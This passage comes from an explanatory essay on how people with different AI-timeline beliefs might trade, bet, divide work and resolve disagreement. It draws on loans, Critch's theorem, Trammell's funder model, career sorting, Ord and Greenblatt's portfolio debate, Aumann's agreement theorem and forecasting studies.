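These bets are about extinction rather than timelines, because Colbourn would still owe money if AI outperformed every human expert in 2027 but he survived. Another commenter offered Grilo a bet that was more directly about timelines. Grilo would pay $50,000 immediately and get $75,000 back if AI couldn't automate the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Grilo declined, partly because $50,000 was a large share of his savings. He also expected AI to automate most software engineering by then, but doubted that this would cause explosive economic growth. The return was too low for him as well, because he thought stocks might grow by 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into about $84,000 over the five and a half years.

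### Would a loan do the same more cheaply?

Colbourn's deal with Grilo works like a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, called it a bad bet by Colbourn's own standards, because an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if everyone died. Colbourn could instead borrow 10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about 15,000 after four years. He would pay at least 5,000 less than under the deal if the world survived and lose nothing if it didn't, so the ordinary loan would be better however likely he thought extinction was.

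Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15% throughout, a €10,000 loan would grow to only about €16,700, so cost alone doesn't justify the bet. But the borrower must put up cryptocurrency worth more than the loan as collateral, and can lose it if prices fall sharply.

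Grilo demanded no collateral, so part of what he stands to gain is compensation for the risk that Colbourn won't pay. Requiring collateral would defeat the purpose of the bet, because if Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 until 2028, he could do better by giving €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself. Yudkowsky, despite his own bet with Caplan, has argued that a pessimist gains nothing financially from a bet secured with collateral.

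The same objection applies to Alice and Bob's swap, since Alice could borrow from a bank and give the money to AI safety. The proposer answered that owing donations to Bob might be less risky for her, because Bob might give her more time to pay. But this only moves the risk to Bob. The proposer conceded that terms strict enough to protect him might leave Alice no better off than a bank loan would.

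Colbourn's main reason for betting was to show publicly how seriously he takes the danger, which a private loan wouldn't do. This is a good reason for him, but some commenters thought it made bets less informative, because onlookers can't infer people's beliefs from the odds if people accept poor odds for publicity. Colbourn had also wanted an opponent who dismissed the danger, but Grilo was a former AI safety donor. He eventually found one in Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction, though their bet was for only $250.

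Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to end the world would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. That doesn't follow for someone like Ruth. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will take longer than five years, in which case she would have to repay the debt. She also wants to prevent a catastrophe, so she has a reason to save money and protect her reputation in case she succeeds.

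The loan objection is much weaker when people exchange work, because a bank can't lend Ruth a programmer who shares her goals. Kokotajlo was asking for people like that.

### Will Ruth keep her side of the deal?

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. He distinguishes *factual trust*, confidence that the other party is keeping the deal, from *counterfactual trust*, confidence that they wouldn't have done the same without the deal.

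Factual trust is easier to establish when the parties can check on each other and stop if one of them cheats. Donors can show receipts. An employer can confirm that Omar has an AI safety job, though not how hard he is trying. But in an exchange across time, Omar has already done his part by the time Ruth's turn comes, so he can no longer threaten to withdraw. Splitting the repayment helps a little: under the deal with bruce, a missed payment in July 2026 would have given 18 months' warning about the larger payment.

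Ord also suggests legal penalties, or deposits that a party forfeits by breaking the deal. A court won't force an actor to make a film, but it can make him pay for breaking his contract. Ruth could accept a similar penalty, although a large deposit would tie up money she wants to spend now. Bets may be hard to enforce legally. Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. bruce published a template for a conditional gift partly because doubts about enforcement seemed to be deterring others.

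Even an honest person might feel obliged to break such a deal. If someone had accepted Kokotajlo's original offer, his turn to act on longer timelines would have begun in late 2025. A year later he thought AI research would probably be fully automated in 2027. He would have had to act as if AI were far away during the years he considered most dangerous. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their outcomes, it would be *wrong* to keep an unenforceable deal if breaking it didn't harm one's reputation. One commenter similarly worried that a bettor nearly certain of doom might spend the money meant for repayment on preventing it. Colbourn replied that this willingness to sacrifice shared trust for short-term gain was part of what had made AI dangerous.

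Counterfactual trust is a problem if Ruth changes her mind. If her credence that AI will arrive in the next five years has fallen below one third when her turn comes, she will prefer other-risk work. She would then move to pandemics even without an agreement, so Omar would gain nothing from her promise. If her credence is still above one third, the promise benefits Omar, but Ruth will be reluctant to keep it because she will believe that doing so does harm.

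According to bruce, Colbourn preferred partners who wouldn't otherwise have given to PauseAI or to other causes popular in effective altruism. Grilo was no longer giving most of his donations to AI safety, so his €10,000 was less likely to have only replaced another gift to that field.

Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people of known good character. An exchange between someone who expects AI in five years and someone who expects it in thirty can't be that short, so it depends heavily on the parties knowing each other well.

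### How an optimal agreement shifts over time

Ruth and Omar could also decide at the start how their joint plan should respond to events. Andrew Critch worked out what the best such plans look like when the parties have different beliefs, and perhaps different values. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the first version of the theorem, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a later one. A plan is Pareto optimal only if, at every stage, it chooses the action with the highest value of

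*w*₁ *P*₁(*events*) *E*₁(*action*) + *w*₂ *P*₂(*events*) *E*₂(*action*)

for some fixed starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Here *Pᵢ*(*events*) is the probability that party *i*'s original beliefs gave to what has happened so far, taking past actions as given. *Eᵢ*(*action*) is the value that party *i* now expects from the action, by their own beliefs and values. The plan therefore gives more weight over time to whoever predicted events better.

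Suppose Ruth and Omar start with equal weights. In the first five years, the plan uses their average credence of 35%, which is just above the break-even of one third, so both work on AI safety. If AI hasn't transformed the world after five years, their weights change according to the chance each had given that outcome, which was 40% for Ruth and 90% for Omar. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 31% and 69% of the total. Ruth's credence for the next five years is 50% and Omar's is 10%, so the plan now uses 0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 10%, or about 22%. That is below the break-even, so both work on other risks.

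The optimal plan in this example is to serve Ruth's timeline first and Omar's later. If each person does one and a half times as much work in the second period as in the first, this plan matches the deal in the earlier table, which both prefer to no agreement. The plan could be different at other starting weights. With 40% on Ruth's beliefs, for example, the joint credence would start at 30%, and both would work on other risks from the beginning.

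When the parties have different values, the shift in weights can amount to a bet. Critch and Russell imagine two people whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. One is 90% sure that the cake is red, and the other is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27 (0.9 × 30), compared with 20 from an equal split. But one gains only if red is more than two thirds likely, and the other only if it is less than one third likely. No single probability meets both conditions, so the deal fails the no-betting test. Their combined value will also be 30, instead of the 40 they would get from an equal split. Ruth and Omar avoid this problem because they have the same values.

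The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Critch calls this assumption critical, because people normally learn from each other while they bargain. The theorem also describes the best plan but does not show that the parties will stick to it. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts with built-in bets could appeal to both sides, but only if the parties still honour them once they know who has won.

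### Patient funders wait while impatient ones spend

Funders may also divide the work over time without an agreement. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same cause but discount future benefits at different rates. In the simplest cases, the more patient funder spends nothing early on and the less patient one spends nothing later. The impatient funder already spends more in the early years than the patient one would like, so the patient funder saves for later years that would otherwise get too little funding.

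Suppose an impatient funder has $8 million and a patient one has $6 million to spend on the same work over three years. Doubling the spending in any year always adds the same amount of good, and savings earn no interest. The patient funder cares equally about all three years, while the impatient one cares half as much about each year as about the year before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
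| Both commit to plans at the same time | $7m | $3.5m | $3.5m |
| The impatient funder commits first | $8m | $3m | $3m |
| A possible agreement | $7.6m | $3.5m | $2.9m |

The impatient funder gains from moving first because it can spend everything in the first year, knowing that the patient funder will then have to cover the other two. The patient funder does worse than if both had committed at the same time. But both would prefer the agreement in the bottom row to the outcome in the row above it. That agreement would require the impatient funder to save $400,000 for the second year and the patient funder to spend slightly more in the second year than in the third.

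Trammell finds the same first-mover advantage in his own model. He also finds that patient funders with a small share of the money benefit most from following their own spending schedule instead of an impatient funder's. This benefit typically grows without limit as their share shrinks towards zero. A small donor with long timelines in a field full of people like Ruth might therefore do best by saving.

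Expecting AI soon resembles impatience in that both give a funder a reason to discount future spending. If there is a constant yearly chance that money will stop being useful, the funder should discount by that chance. Ruth's 60% over five years is about 17% a year, and Omar's 10% is about 2%. On this basis, Ruth should spend early and Omar should wait, as in Trammell's model.

But Ruth's discount rate comes from a belief, so it should change with the evidence. If five years pass without transformative AI and she then sees a 50% chance of it arriving in the next five, her rate falls to about 13% a year. An impatient funder has no such reason to change. Early spending can also reduce existential risk, which benefits patient funders too. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* gives reasons to invest now and give later, but offers no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk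 changes over time.

In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell doubted that patient donors should spend more in response to COVID-19, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors would pay to limit it. An AI takeover could also happen within a few years, but the damage would be permanent, so Omar can't leave the problem to impatient donors merely because it is urgent.

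## When specializing by belief beats following the consensus

Trammell's patient and impatient funders divide the years between them without an agreement, because each can see what the other spends. People choosing careers could similarly divide the causes, with those who have short timelines going into AI safety and those who have long timelines going into work on other risks. Whether this does more good than following the consensus depends on how the group follows it.

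The group might *herd*, meaning that everyone separately chooses the field that ranks first at the consensus credence, however many others choose it. Or it might make a joint plan, using the same credence to decide how many people to send into each field. A good plan spreads people out until one more person would do as much good in either field. If the consensus credence that AI comes soon is 57%, a herding group sends everyone into AI safety, while a planning group might send only a little over half.

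### Ten people and two fields

Suppose ten people with the same values each choose a field, and let *x* be the share who choose AI safety. At a credence *p* that AI comes soon, the total value of their work is

*V* = *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*).

The natural logarithm, ln, gives both fields diminishing returns, since each doubling of the number of people in a field adds the same amount. For simplicity, the model counts AI safety work only if AI comes soon, and work on other risks only if AI comes later. The totals are negative, but only the differences between them matter.

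If a group has a credence of *p* and puts a share *x* of its work into AI safety, the marginal value of AI safety work is *p*/*x*, and that of work on other risks is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). These are equal when *x* = *p*, so a group with a credence of 57% should put 57% of its work into AI safety.

Each person can use the same expressions with their own credence to choose where to work. AI safety is the better choice if *p*/*x* > (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which simplifies to *p* > *x*. Someone with a credence of 50% should therefore join AI safety if 30% of the group works there, but not if 70% does.

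Now suppose four of the ten have a credence of 0.9 and the other six have a credence of 0.35, for an average of 0.57. If they act on their own beliefs while watching what the others do, the four go into AI safety and the share there stops at 40%. None of the other six wants to join, because that share is already higher than their credence of 0.35.

The table compares the outcomes at the average credence. Its last column replaces the logarithms with square roots, which also give diminishing returns.

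| | Share in AI safety | Value with logarithms | Value with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 100% | −∞ | 0.570 |
| Sorting by belief | 40% | −0.742 | 0.694 |
| Joint plan | 57% (64% with square roots) | −0.683 | 0.714 |

Herding does so badly with logarithmic returns because it leaves nobody working on other risks, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which exaggerates the harm. With square-root returns, an empty field is worth zero, and sorting still achieves 86% of the best plan's improvement over herding.

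The gap between sorting and planning is small. With logarithms, it is 0.059, which is what the group would lose if everyone did 5.7% less work. (Six people in AI safety is as close as the group can get to 57% without someone splitting their time, and that scores −0.685.)

### Sorting counts heads

In another group of ten, six people have a credence of 0.8 and four have a credence of 0.1. The average is 0.52. Sorting puts the six in AI safety, because only their credence is above 0.6. The joint plan would put 52% there, so this time sorting sends too many people into AI safety, though the loss is only about 1.3% of the group's work.

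Sorting misses the average credence because each person has only one career, however sure they are. The four people at 0.9 raise the group's average to 57%, but they can fill only four of the ten places. If they were certain that AI would come soon, and the other six were certain that it wouldn't, the average would be 40% and sorting would match the plan exactly. The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap between the share and the average credence, so the loss from a 17-point gap is about four and a half times the loss from an 8-point gap.

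People who share a forecast can still spread out, because herding comes from ignoring what others are doing. If all ten people had a credence of 57% and watched one another, they would join AI safety until its share reached 57% and then stop.

Disagreement does help people decide who goes where. When ten people have the same credence and the share has reached 57%, each is indifferent between the fields, so they have to choose in turn or let someone assign them. If they all learn at the same time that pandemic work is short of people, they might all move to it at once.

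### Why the joint plan is not a trade

The plan for the first group needs one or two of the six long-timelines people to work on AI safety. By their own credence, they would do about two and a half times as much good if they went back. The six think the plan is worse than sorting (−0.745 against −0.653), while the four short-timelines people think it is much better (−0.590 against −0.876).

So the plan does more good at the average credence, but it isn't better for both sides than the default. Because expected gains are linear in the credence, any agreement that both sides liked would also be good at the average. This model has no such agreement, because moving the share above 40% is worse by the credence of the six, and moving it below 40% is worse by the credence of the four. To carry out the plan, the group would need a common employer, or the four would have to offer something in return,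 such as the later pandemic work that Ruth could promise Omar.

### When sorting wins anyway

Planning takes time, so in the first group, sorting is better if planning would use more than 5.7% of everyone's work, or about three weeks a year. In the second group, the threshold is less than a week a year. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why a real community can't just work out its ideal allocation and adopt it. The allocation is very hard to know, and some people won't change jobs to fit it. If the community is far from the ideal, one person's best move may also differ from what it would be if everyone else were in the right place.

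A plan based on average credences also gives people a reason to exaggerate. The four, who would like more people in AI safety, could raise the average by claiming to be certain that AI will come soon, and the six could lower it by claiming to be certain that it won't. If everyone did this, the average stated credence would be 40%, and the plan would put as many people in AI safety as sorting does. The second group would end up at 60% in the same way. The plan improves on sorting only if people report their beliefs honestly or the planner can tell when they don't.

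The consensus may also be wrong. For the first group, sorting does more good than the plan if the best-supported credence is below about 48%. Suppose the four are overconfident and should have said 0.6. The average would then be 45%, and the plan based on 57% would overshoot by more than sorting falls short. Sorting wouldn't change, because 0.6 is still above 0.4. But Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress. If the group's average were too low for similar reasons, sorting would do even worse in the first group, where it puts fewer people in AI safety than the plan, and better in the second, where it puts more.

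Finally, people may do better work in the field they believe in. Suppose each of the six would be 25% less productive in AI safety. The best plan would then move only one of them, and its advantage over sorting would shrink to about 2% of the group's work. If they would be only half as productive there, moving even one wouldn't help, so sorting would be best. Sorting is worse for people like Ana and Ben, whose skills are better suited to the field they believe in less.

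### When sorting fails

Specializing by belief does more good than following the consensus if returns diminish and some people's credences are higher than the current share of people working on AI safety while others' are lower. This share should be measured across everyone in the two fields. If 95% of them already worked on AI safety, even the four people with a credence of 0.9 would do more good in the other field.

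Sorting also goes wrong if nearly everyone is on one side and people choose a field by their own credence alone. Suppose nine people have a credence of 0.6 and one has a credence of 0.1. The nine all go into AI safety, although the group's average credence is only 0.55. Judged by that average, this is as bad as losing a third of the group's work. If the nine took account of one another's choices, only 60% of the group would go into AI safety, and the loss would be about 0.5%. Many forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026, so a community of people worried about catastrophes could easily become this one-sided.

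If returns don't diminish, herding can be the right plan. In the original table of values, a year of work is worth the same however many people do it. At Ruth and Omar's consensus credence of 35%, a year of AI safety work is worth 4.8 and a year of other-risk work 4.6. If both work on AI safety, the total is 9.6, slightly more than the 9.4 from dividing the work.

Increasing returns make the case for herding much stronger. A campaign for a hotline between nuclear powers, for example, might achieve nothing until it is large enough to get governments' attention. If each field's value rose with the square of the number of people in it, sending all ten people in the first group to AI safety would be worth 0.57 at their average credence, while sorting them by belief would be worth 0.25.

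The result also depends on the model's assumption that each kind of work counts in only one case. Suppose instead that the original table gives the relative value of work in each field and that returns are logarithmic. The best share for AI safety is then (2 + 8*p*)/(8 + 4*p*). At a credence of 0.35 this is 51%, so one of the six would join the four in AI safety without being asked, bringing the share to 50%. The plan would put about 64% there. Sorting would still beat herding, but belief would no longer fully determine who works in which field.

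### Coordinating in a community

80,000 Hours uses the term *single-player* thinking for choosing the best remaining option while assuming that nobody else will change what they do. Sorting works this way, since each person takes the current share as given. The alternative is a *portfolio approach*, in which members list the best opportunities open to the community, work out the best spread of people across them, and then ask what they can do to bring the community closer to that spread.

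Even if everyone agreed on which problems mattered most, 80,000 Hours would have only about 40% of the community work on the top problem. It would put another 23% into the next one or two, 12% into research on which problems matter most, 15% into neglected areas that might later prove important, and 10% into work with a high chance of success. It warns that any of these figures could be off by ten points or more.

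One reason for people to spread out across areas is that work in each area has diminishing returns. Another is that work in an unfamiliar area produces information the whole community can use. Trying several areas also builds expertise and contacts that take years to acquire, which would help if the top priority changed.

80,000 Hours adds that the spread should be wider if people disagree about priorities. In the ten-person model, this is true only when disagreement brings the average closer to the middle. A group whose members all say 0.57 should spread out exactly as much as a group whose members disagree but average 0.57.

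The portfolio approach also changes how a person should count their own impact. Suppose Amy takes an AI safety job worth 10 units, and there is an 80% chance that Bob would otherwise have taken it and done it equally well. On a simple calculation, Amy's impact is only 2 units. But she has also freed Bob to do something else. If he does pandemic work worth 6 units instead, she should add 80% of 6, for a total of 6.8.

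That total depends on how Amy values what Bob does next. If she has short timelines and thinks his pandemic work is worth only 2 units, her total is 3.6. People who agree about priorities therefore have more reason to care about freeing one another up for other work. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that comparative advantage matters only if other people react to your choice, and people who radically disagree with you probably won't.

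This could happen in the second group of ten. Three of the six people in AI safety could leave for other-risk work, cutting AI safety's share from 60% to 30%, and nobody with a credence of 0.1 would replace them. If everyone had a credence of 0.52 instead, others would start moving into AI safety as soon as its share fell noticeably below 52%.

### Ord's portfolio of time horizons

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord applies the idea of a portfolio to the timing of AI work. He mainly argues that most people should have a broad spread of probabilities, rather than short or long timelines, because well-informed experts disagree so much. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, you would have to think your intellectual peers are unlikely to see things more clearly than you, when they do so about half the time.

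Ord wants the community to hedge against early AI by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do so much of it that they are betting on early arrival.

Ord argues for slower projects using the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time, which reduces the book's expected value by about 20%. A reduction of that size rarely changes which project someone should choose, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

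Some slow projects grow over time. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Organisations, political movements and new research fields can grow in a similar way.

A longer wait also changes which projects make sense. Ord says that trying to build a European alternative to an American AI project is pointless if AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. He also expects longer timelines to bring different political leaders, and perhaps different leading companies and AI methods, so he gives less weight to plans tailored to the world of 2026.

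According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his interview with Wiblin, Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible period, but doesn't think each person has to prepare for all of them. It is fine to plan for one date, but a mistake to treat that date as certain and let everyone else plan for the same one, which is close to what herding means here.

Ord's portfolio is mainly about AI, so it gives Omar an option that the simple proposal leaves out. Given his long timelines, he could train future AI policy experts or help found a research field instead of working on pandemics. In the original table, AI safety work is worth 2 units if AI comes later. That may be right for research on today's systems, but it could be too low for projects designed to mature over decades. If such a project were worth 7 units if AI came later and nothing if it came soon, Omar would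 value it at 6.3 units, compared with 5.6 for other-risk work.

### The reply that most people should focus on short timelines

In the leading comment on *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that people should have broad distributions, but thinks most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on short timelines. He puts about a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

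Greenblatt thinks each person's work does more good if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the risk will be higher. It is also easier to plan for a world much like the present one, and people tend to think more clearly about a danger that is close and concrete.

He also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay fairly useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Forethought supports part of this, noting that the community now doing urgent AI safety research could move on to other problems later. But some long-term work suffers if it is delayed. For example, Forethought expects that building a strong AI safety field in China would take a long time.

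Greenblatt and Ord disagree less than it might seem, because "most people" is compatible with a portfolio. In the logarithmic model, someone who gives early AI a 50% chance and thinks work does three times as much good in that case should want 75% of people to focus on it. If 90% already did, the next person should do something else, even by Greenblatt's reasoning. The best choice therefore depends partly on how many people work on each period now, which neither Greenblatt nor Ord has measured.

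The counterargument Greenblatt finds most appealing is that much of the effort should go into making the future better if humanity keeps control of AI, and that this work does more good on long timelines. He doubts both claims but is very unsure. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively accept the second.

A later post on the blog Multiplier combines probability and leverage in a single calculation. It starts with Greenblatt's rough probabilities for when the most important decisions about AI will be made in each period. It then multiplies the probabilities for the years before 2029 by three, because work does more good then, and those for the years after 2036 by a third.

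| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The post applies these weights to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the degree, they score 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With it, they miss the first period but score 1.4 × 45 = 63. After the adjustment for leverage, getting the degree scores about 60 and starting work at once scores 87. A small part of this adjustment is enough to reverse the choice, because the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 does 1.2 times as much good as work in the next two periods.

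If returns in each period were logarithmic, the adjusted shares would also be the best division of the community's effort. More than half of that effort would be for 2029 or later, even after a large bonus for early work. The post's author suspects that the AI safety field's present spread is close to this. But the multipliers are crudely adapted from survey answers to a slightly different question, and the author says they could be totally wrong.

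### Specialising by position

People can also divide the work when they agree about timelines. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who work at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same credences. An employee at an AI company can influence its safety policy this month, while a student probably couldn't get a job there before AI arrived if timelines are very short.

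If everyone in the ten-person model has a credence of 57%, they can still divide the work: the people best placed to act early take the early work, and the rest prepare for later. Benjamin Todd made a similar point to the podcast host Qureshi in May 2026. A new graduate and a senior official have very different kinds of influence, so they needn't both bet on the shortest timeline.

Delaney's other considerations, some of which resemble Greenblatt's, are about how the whole community should lean. Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from short-timelines work to long-timelines work than the reverse, because if AI is slow to arrive there will be time to make a new plan. But he makes an exception for work such as building a movement, which can't be rushed at the end.

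Two of his considerations favor focusing on different scenarios, depending on how likely a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so people should focus on preventing a catastrophe in that case. If a catastrophe is very likely, an early arrival may be almost hopeless, and people can do more in the slower cases, where they have a realistic chance of success. Two people with the same timelines could therefore choose different work because they disagree about the risk.

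Delaney also gives reasons to act on longer timelines. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some international agreements need many steps in sequence, and a future US government might be more willing than the Trump administration to regulate AI. Overall, he finds the reasons for acting on short timelines slightly stronger, and suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

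Sorting by belief and sorting by position often lead to the same jobs, since people at AI companies often have short timelines. But they can lead to different jobs for someone like a long-timelines employee on an AI company's safety team. Sorting by belief might lead her to leave for pandemic work. Delaney would advise her to stay focused on the short-timelines scenarios that her position lets her influence, as long as she gives them a reasonable probability and the team isn't already crowded.

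## Whether disagreement about timelines lasts, and whether a community should want it to

Sorting people by belief works only while they disagree. But Aumann's agreement theorem implies that two rational people who started from the same assumptions couldn't knowingly stay 50 percentage points apart, as Ruth and Omar do.

### Aumann's theorem

A *prior* is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing any evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give a claim after seeing some. A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

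When Omar hears that Ruth is at 60%, he learns that she has probably seen something that points to early AI, and he adjusts his own estimate. Ruth learns something from how far he moves, and adjusts hers in turn. If both keep reasoning like this, they end up with the same number, even if they never show each other their evidence.

That number can differ from the average. Suppose Ruth and Omar both began at 30% and then saw independent evidence. Ruth's evidence multiplied the odds of early AI by 3.5 and took her to 60%, while Omar's divided them by about 3.9 and took him to 10%. Someone who began at 30% and saw both sets of evidence would be at 28%. The break-even of one third in the original table of values lies between that 28% and the average of 35%.

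If they had both begun at 5%, both would have seen evidence *for* early AI, and their combined evidence would justify a credence of 76%, higher than either of theirs. That is just past the point at which the DNA screening project, which they both liked, becomes worse than the default. So an agreement that both parties like can still be a mistake given their combined evidence, and they should share their evidence before they sign anything.

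### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a related result about trade. They allow people to start with different beliefs about the outcome. Private information still gives them no reason to trade if four conditions hold:

- Before the information arrives, no trade could help one person without hurting another.
- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
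- Everyone agrees on how likely each piece of information would be under each outcome.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone accepts it.

This is because an offer to bet is itself evidence. One of their examples, adapted here for Ruth and Omar, has five possible signals. Ruth wins a dollar from Omar if AI comes soon and pays him a dollar if it doesn't.

| Signal | Probability of this signal and AI soon | Probability of this signal and AI later |
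|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The signal is a whole number from 1 to 5. Ruth can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Omar can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. Ruth knows only that it is 3 or 4, which makes early AI two-thirds likely, so the bet looks good to her. Omar knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes late AI two-thirds likely, so the bet looks good to him too.

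But Omar would refuse if he saw signal 1. So if Ruth saw "1 or 2", she would take his acceptance to mean 2, where she probably loses, and refuse. By the same reasoning, Omar would refuse if he saw "4 or 5". So when Ruth sees "3 or 4" and Omar accepts, she can infer that the signal is 3, where the odds are even. If she dislikes risk at all, she turns the bet down.

This theorem is a problem for deals that attract people only because they disagree, such as Priya and Jonas's fund. A job swap like Ana and Ben's and the joint projects avoid this problem because they improve on an arrangement that was already wasteful.

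### Which assumptions fail for timelines

The common prior is the most doubtful assumption. Some people start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and others from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. People with different starting points can keep disagreeing even after discussion has made everyone's beliefs public, as in the model in *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2009).

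Milgrom and Stokey's third condition, that people agree on how to interpret evidence, fails too. Tadepalli drew a different conclusion from the same METR finding than Lifland and colleagues did. Sharing the evidence doesn't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what it means.

Common knowledge is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Forecasters publish medians for different targets, and Ruth rarely knows Omar's whole distribution. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four more assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. Two of them are common knowledge of which prior the two people share and common knowledge that each person updates on it correctly.

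In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) found that laboratory subjects kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to reach agreement. Subjects discounted information when they had to infer it from what other people did, but not when they saw it directly. The researchers' explanation is that people are too sceptical of one another's judgment. If that holds outside the laboratory, Ruth will shift Omar's view more by showing him her evidence than by telling him her estimate.

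### Moving toward one's peers, or standing firm

The failure of Aumann's assumptions explains why people disagree, but it doesn't show that they should. If two friends add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45, neither has much reason to trust their own answer over the other's. The philosopher David Christensen uses this example to argue that people should move their views toward those of others who are as well informed and careful as they are.

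Different priors are a weak defence of lasting disagreement. Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that Omar has no basis for trusting his own prior more than Ruth's unless he thinks that whatever produced his was substantially better at tracking the truth. If Omar thinks change is usually slow because he trained in public health, and Ruth thinks it can be fast because she trained in computing, each could easily have had the other's prior. Cowen and Hanson go further in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, where they argue that much ordinary disagreement comes from people assuming that they reason better than others, an assumption they condemn when others make it.

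A good track record could justify keeping one's view despite disagreement, but the records are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in a 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts in each field did about equally well overall. But Todd found that AI company leaders had been more accurate than superforecasters about recent AI progress. Someone who read a leader's forecast of "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have done pretty well. This gives Omar some reason to move further than Ruth, at least on near-term questions.

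The case for standing firm is stronger when peers' views aren't independent. If ten of Ruth's colleagues hold short timelines because they all read the same report, Omar should treat them as closer to one witness than ten. Deferring can also hurt the group, because once everyone has moved to the average, nobody can tell what any of them would have thought alone, and the next person to take an average will count the most influential opinions several times. But Omar can avoid this by keeping a record of his own estimate, even if he no longer believes it.

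### What happened when forecasters argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study from April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder and others in effective altruism. Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

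| Group median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

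The gap shrank by about a fifth, nearly all of it because the concerned participants changed their views, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The two groups also didn't expect the next few years to settle the question. One of the best cruxes they found was whether a body such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap.

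Much of the disagreement in this study of AI risk was about timing. The groups nearly agreed on how likely AI was to do severe harm over a thousand years, and on whether very capable AI would exist by 2100. They were 405 years apart on when AI would replace humans as the main influence on events. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so these people were probably harder to persuade than a typical pair like Ruth and Omar.

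### Whether events do better than argument

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So an average of the experts' distributions has roughly twice the variance of a typical expert's own. Someone who adopted this average would usually become less certain, as Ord recommends.

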